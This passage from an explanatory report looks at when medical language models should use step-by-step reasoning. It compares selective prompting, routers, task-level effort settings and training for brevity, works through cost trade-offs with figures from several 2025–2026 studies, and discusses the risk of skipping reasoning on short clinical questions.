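A clinic that has to keep its data on-premises benefits less from falling cloud prices, because they don't add memory or speed to its own graphics card. It can still download better models, which also account for part of the fall in cloud prices. In Medmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.397, while Qwen3 8B, released a year later, scored 0.502 with reasoning on. The two models take up about the same memory, so a clinic could switch to Qwen3 8B without buying anything, as long as its staff could accept the longer wait.

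## Using reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning corrects some answers and wastes tokens on others, using it selectively would keep most of the accuracy and save most of the cost. The model can decide when to reason, a separate program can pick out the questions that need it, the operator can set the effort for each kind of task, or the developer can train the model to answer better without reasoning.

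### Letting the model decide

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, tested the simplest method, which they call Selective Chain-of-Thought. It is a single prompt with two steps:

1. The model judges whether the question requires reasoning or only recall.
2. If the question requires reasoning, the model writes out its steps and then answers. Otherwise it answers at once.

The group compared this prompt with one that always asks for the steps, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models without a reasoning mode. The test questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and HeadQA, a Spanish exam set from which they used 244 questions. They report that this prompt took 13–45% less time and used 8–47% fewer tokens, with an accuracy loss of at most about 4%.

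The accuracy losses are expressed in relative terms, and the largest is 2.9 percentage points. The savings are less consistent than the ranges suggest. Llama's token use fell by only 3% on MedMCQA and rose by 1% on HeadQA and 7% on PubMedQA. Llama finished HeadQA 19% faster despite writing slightly more text, so some of the time saved was probably due to differences in how busy the machine was.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much the written steps had added, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test the models without them. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two models with and without a step-by-step instruction in *AdaThink-Med*, but their setup differed, so the comparison is rough. All figures are in percentage points.

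| Model and test | Gain from always writing steps | Change from writing them selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | +13.4 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | +1.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA | +9.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedMCQA | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PubMedQA | +0.4 | −0.4 |

On MedQA, Llama kept nearly all of its gain, while Qwen lost about a quarter. On PubMedQA the gain was small to begin with, so a clinic could skip the reasoning steps. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

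On MedQA, the selective prompt saved Qwen about 70 tokens per question, or 70 cents per thousand questions at $10 per million tokens. Qwen also gave about 25 fewer right answers per thousand questions, so the prompt saved less than three cents per lost answer, which is a poor trade. On PubMedQA, the prompt halved Qwen's output with almost no loss of accuracy.

Tests outside medicine suggest that larger models are better at choosing how much to reason. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that lets a model make this choice on mathematics, science and programming questions. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens, which fits the results for Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. Its average score rose from 73.9% with constant reasoning to 80.8%, and its output fell from 8,900 to 7,400 tokens. But two mid-sized models, gpt-oss-20b and Seed-OSS-36B,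 scored 3.5 and 5.2 points lower.

### A router that sorts the questions

A router is a separate program that reads the question and picks the mode. *SynapseRoute* describes one built for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 6,365 medical multiple-choice questions. The model answered every question in both modes. A question was labelled "thinking" if only reasoning got it right, and "non-thinking" if only direct answering did. If both modes were right, the question got the label of the cheaper one.

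They then converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the label. The classifier matched the label on 74% of the test questions, compared with about 73% for a 4-billion-parameter language model trained for the same task.

On the 1,273 test questions, direct answering scored 57.7%, constant reasoning 82.7% and the router 83.9%, with 40% fewer tokens than constant reasoning. The scores and labels are enough to work out how the two modes overlapped:

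| Result | Questions | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes right | 611 | 480 |
| Only reasoning right | 442 | 347 |
| Only direct answering right | 124 | 97 |
| Neither right | 96 | 75 |

The router's choice differed from the label on about 306 questions but lost a right answer on only 109 of them. On the other 200 or so, it mostly wasted tokens by reasoning about questions the model could have answered directly.

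The router answered 15 more questions correctly than constant reasoning did, which may be luck. Skipping reasoning gained it some correct answers and lost it others, but only the difference is known. The lead would be statistically significant in a paired test only if the router had lost fewer than about 18 answers.

Direct answering correctly answered 124 of the questions that reasoning got wrong, or 56%, almost the same as its 58% on the questions that reasoning got right. Questions that reasoning gets wrong should usually be harder for direct answering too, so many of the reasoning failures may have been accidents that a router can't predict, such as an unlucky run or an answer that the grading program couldn't read.

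Routers also fall well short of a perfect one in general tests. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers that choose between different models, which is a related but harder job than choosing between two modes. The best router on each of five benchmarks scored 10 to 30 points below a router that always picks a model with the right answer. Choosing whichever model had worked on similar past questions did about as well as any more elaborate method. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training together added only 1.2 points on average.

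Most of the shortfall came from questions that few of the models could answer. Lu and colleagues think routers learn which model is best overall rather than which one suits a particular question. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that a large gap between a router and a perfect one shows that some model could answer the questions correctly, but not that any rule could pick that model in advance.

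### When a router pays

The overlap between the two modes provides enough data for a worked example. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 questions like these to a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. A direct answer takes 5 tokens and a reasoned one about 790, as with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ideal router uses reasoning only for the 347 questions that need it. The example's router chooses the wrong mode for one question in ten in every row of the table above.

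| Policy | Right answers | Questions reasoned about | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 577 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Always reason | 827 | 1,000 | $7.90 |
| Router, wrong on 1 in 10 | 880 | 378 | $3.01 |
| Perfect router | 924 | 347 | $2.77 |

The router beats constant reasoning on both accuracy and cost. Its real cost would be somewhat higher, because the questions that need reasoning tend to use more tokens than average. If its error rate is *e*, the number of right answers is

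$$924 - 444\,e,$$

because only the 347 questions that need reasoning and the 97 that reasoning spoils can turn into lost answers. The router falls behind constant reasoning when *e* passes 97/444, or about 22%. At 30% it gives 36 fewer right answers and saves $4.41, which comes to 12 cents per lost answer. By the Heidelberg figure of roughly one cent per second for a radiologist's time, the router stops paying if a wrong answer costs a doctor more than 12 seconds.

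This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the router can correctly answer the 97 questions that only direct answering got right. If direct answering got all of those right by chance and the router gets none of them, it gives 792 correct answers at a 10% error rate, 35 fewer than constant reasoning. It then saves 14 cents for each correct answer lost. A router of this kind can save tokens but can't raise accuracy. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same result for a model that learned to choose its own reasoning length on mathematics problems.

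Routers also cost something to run. A logistic regression costs almost nothing, but some routers ask the model to answer several times and reason only if the answers disagree. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, worked out when this stops paying. They were choosing between a small and a large model, but the arithmetic also works for two modes. Let a direct answer cost 1 unit and a reasoned answer γ units. If the router collects *k* direct answers for every question and then reasons on a share *r* of them, it costs *k* + *r*γ per question, so it is cheaper than constant reasoning only if

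$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1 - r}.$$

With one-letter answers, γ is 790/5 = 158. With ten trial answers and *r* = 0.38, the router saves tokens if γ is above 16, so it easily does so here. If a patient's question takes a 400-token reply, a reasoned reply uses 1,190 tokens and γ is about 3. The router then still saves tokens with one trial reply (1/0.62 = 1.6), but not with two (2/0.62 = 3.2). Routing by disagreement between trial replies therefore saves tokens on exam questions but usually not in conversations.

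Pishehvar and colleagues recommend comparing any router with a simple estimate of difficulty. On a made-up arithmetic test, disagreement between answers looked like an excellent signal, but counting the digits and operations in the question worked equally well. Medical questions carry a similar risk, because a program that only counted words was fairly good at separating recall questions from multi-step ones.

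A router is also of little use when reasoning barely improves a model's score. On MedQA, turning reasoning off for every question lowers Claude Opus 5's score by only half a point, so a clinic using that model for similar questions could do without both reasoning and a router.

### Setting the effort by task

Operators often know the type of task in advance, as with a program that only codes tumours. The evidence on single tasks supports leaving reasoning off for coding tumours and on for finding errors in a patient's case. Token ranges such as those Bi, Chen and colleagues propose for real-time and critical use are a weaker guide, because little evidence supports their boundaries.

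The source of a question can help an operator decide whether to use reasoning. *SynapseRoute* labeled nearly 60% of its US licensing questions as needing reasoning, but fewer than 10% of the questions in CareQA, which come from Spain's specialist training exams and mostly ask for basic facts. Turning reasoning off for all of CareQA would therefore lose at most one answer in ten, without a classifier to choose the mode for each question.

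Different steps of one task may need different reasoning settings. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested models on clinical calculations, with tools for finding the right data and formula. Reasoning made every model more precise with numbers but worse at some part of choosing or using the tools. One of Qwen3-235B's tool scores fell from 38.3 to 30.6. *MedMCP-Calc* attributes the decline to models relying on what they remember when they reason at length. An operator could try leaving reasoning off while the model gathers data and turning it on for the arithmetic.

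Another approach is to start with low reasoning effort and raise it only after a failure. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science questions and programming in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. The models could not reliably pick the right effort level from the task description. Starting at the lowest level and moving up whenever a check found the answer wrong did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the commercial models.

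The approach is harder to use in medicine because it depends on checking the model's answers. Programming tasks have tests and practice exams have answer keys, but a doctor asking about a real patient has neither. Some tasks allow partial checks. For example, a program can reject a tumour code that isn't in the catalogue, but it can't detect that a valid code is for the wrong lobe of the lung. The approach suits tasks with such checks much better than diagnosis.

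Sun and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. Inkling, an open-weight model, solved 16 more science questions overall at medium effort than at low effort. But it failed all four medium-effort attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some of these reversals are chance, but a clinic can't assume that more effort only adds right answers.

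### Training the model to reason less

A developer can also reward a model for being brief when it is sure. Rui and colleagues had a model answer each training question several times and scored the question's difficulty as

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H_i\right).$$

*G* is the number of attempts, *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if attempt *i* is right and 0 if not, and *H*<sub>i</sub> is the model's uncertainty about the text it wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. If six of eight attempts are right and each has an uncertainty of 0.2, *D* is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325. Training then rewards short right answers on easier questions and longer reasoning when the model gets a hard question wrong.

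The second reward was necessary. Models trained with other methods that rewarded only brevity ended up giving very short, poor answers.

Using far fewer tokens lowered accuracy only slightly on average, but Llama's accuracy on MedQA fell from 72.5% to 67.0% as its replies shrank from 438 tokens to 36. Qwen gained 0.8 points on MedQA. Three clinicians graded free-text answers about 796 real stroke cases. They rated the shorter answers slightly more accurate than those of a model trained without the length reward, at 83.2% against 81.7% for diagnosis.

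The KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, took a different route. They didn't try to shorten the reasoning. They trained Gemma-4-31B-IT's direct answers and its reasoning separately, which produced two versions of the medical model KMed-31B. For direct answering they first trained four specialists:

- One answered MedQA training questions with the options removed, and another answered MedMCQA questions that the original Gemma got right only some of the time. Both earned a reward for matching the answer key.
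- A third predicted diagnoses from about 13,000 published cases, which a language model had rewritten to remove giveaway test results.
- The fourth practised simulated conversations with patients and clinicians. It first imitated replies from a stronger model, and then a language model graded its own replies against written criteria.

The reasoning version used the same kinds of specialist except the one for questions without options.

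The team then merged the specialists into one model. For each token in a reply from the merged model, the training program compared the probability *q* from the specialist with the probability *q*₀ from Gemma before any instruction training. The training signal was log *q* − log *q*₀, minus its average over the tokens the model might have written there. Tokens that specialist training had made unusually likely therefore became more likely in the merged model.

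| Test | Direct answering, before → after | Reasoning, before → after | Gap between modes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 93.08 → 94.38 | 94.41 → 94.38 | 1.33 → 0.00 |
| MedXpertQA Text | 53.86 → 56.32 | 58.62 → 58.64 | 4.76 → 2.32 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 → 50.20 | 41.97 → 59.18 | 4.05 → 8.98 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 → 41.87 | 23.80 → 51.48 | 0.85 → 9.61 |

On the exams, the training hardly changed the scores with reasoning, probably because reasoning already made use of most of this model's knowledge. It did raise the scores for direct answers, by as much as reasoning had added before the training on MedQA and by about half as much on MedXpertQA.

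On the conversations, by contrast, the reasoning mode improved more, though both modes improved greatly. A good reply depends on noticing what the user left out and whether the request rests on a mistake, and the simulated conversations taught the model to check for both. Reasoning may let it do this before replying, though the KMed team did not test this explanation.

Length accounts for part of the improvement. KMed-31B's direct replies on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with roughly 2,600 for the original Gemma. After OpenAI's length correction, the direct mode's gain shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. Length would explain the whole gap between the two modes if the reasoned replies were about 1,200 characters longer than the direct ones, but that seems unlikely. Partway through its training, the conversation specialist with reasoning averaged about 4,400 characters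 and scored 31.9 after the correction, 6.7 points above the finished direct model. Some of the gap between the modes is therefore probably not due to length.

KMed-31B also makes selective use harder because each mode has its own weights. A clinic that routed questions between the modes would have to hold both sets of weights in memory, which at 4 bits per parameter takes about 31 GB instead of 16.

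### When the easy-looking question is the dangerous one

Routers learn from exam questions, where short questions are usually easy. Patients and busy doctors also write short questions, but often because they have left out important details. A router trained on exams will tend to have the model answer those questions directly, without reasoning.

*SynapseRoute* presents one example as a case of overthinking. The exam question is whether a patient who has had diabetes for a year, with no other complications, should have an eye examination. When the model reasoned, it recalled that guidelines differ for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, noted that the question didn't give the type, and chose the wrong option. When it answered directly, it chose the right one. By the guidelines the model recalled, someone with type 2 needs the examination at diagnosis, while someone with type 1 can wait several years.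 Hesitating over the type lost the model a point on the exam, but a doctor in a clinic should ask which type the patient has.

Accuracy scores also treat all mistakes as equal. The router in the worked example sent 35 of the 1,000 questions to direct answering when only reasoning would have got them right. A wrong answer about the name of a stem cell does no harm, while a wrong answer about a child's dose could be fatal. A clinic should therefore weigh the cost of reasoning against the cost of the error. If *c* is the extra cost of reasoning on a question and *h* the cost of a wrong answer, reasoning is worth it when

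$$p > \frac{c}{h},$$

where *p* is the chance that reasoning corrects the answer minus the chance that it spoils a right one. Suppose a mistake would cost $100 to put right. The tokens cost 0.8 cents, so a net chance of about 1 in 13,000 is enough. If a doctor also waits 16 seconds, at about a cent per second, the threshold rises to roughly 1 in 600. Saving tokens is therefore a poor reason to skip reasoning on anything that affects treatment, unless the clinic's hardware can't keep up or reasoning is known to hurt on that task.

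A router can also be cautious by answering directly only when the model is very sure. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a router that does this with a compressed model. It sets a separate confidence threshold for each model and type of decision, and passes on any decision that falls below it. The thresholds are chosen so that the answers it keeps have an estimated rate of disagreement with the larger, uncompressed model below a limit such as 5%. The two models disagreed on 45% of the decisions that the router passed on. However, the larger model may itself be wrong, and the question of which disagreements would matter to a patient is left to a later study with clinicians.
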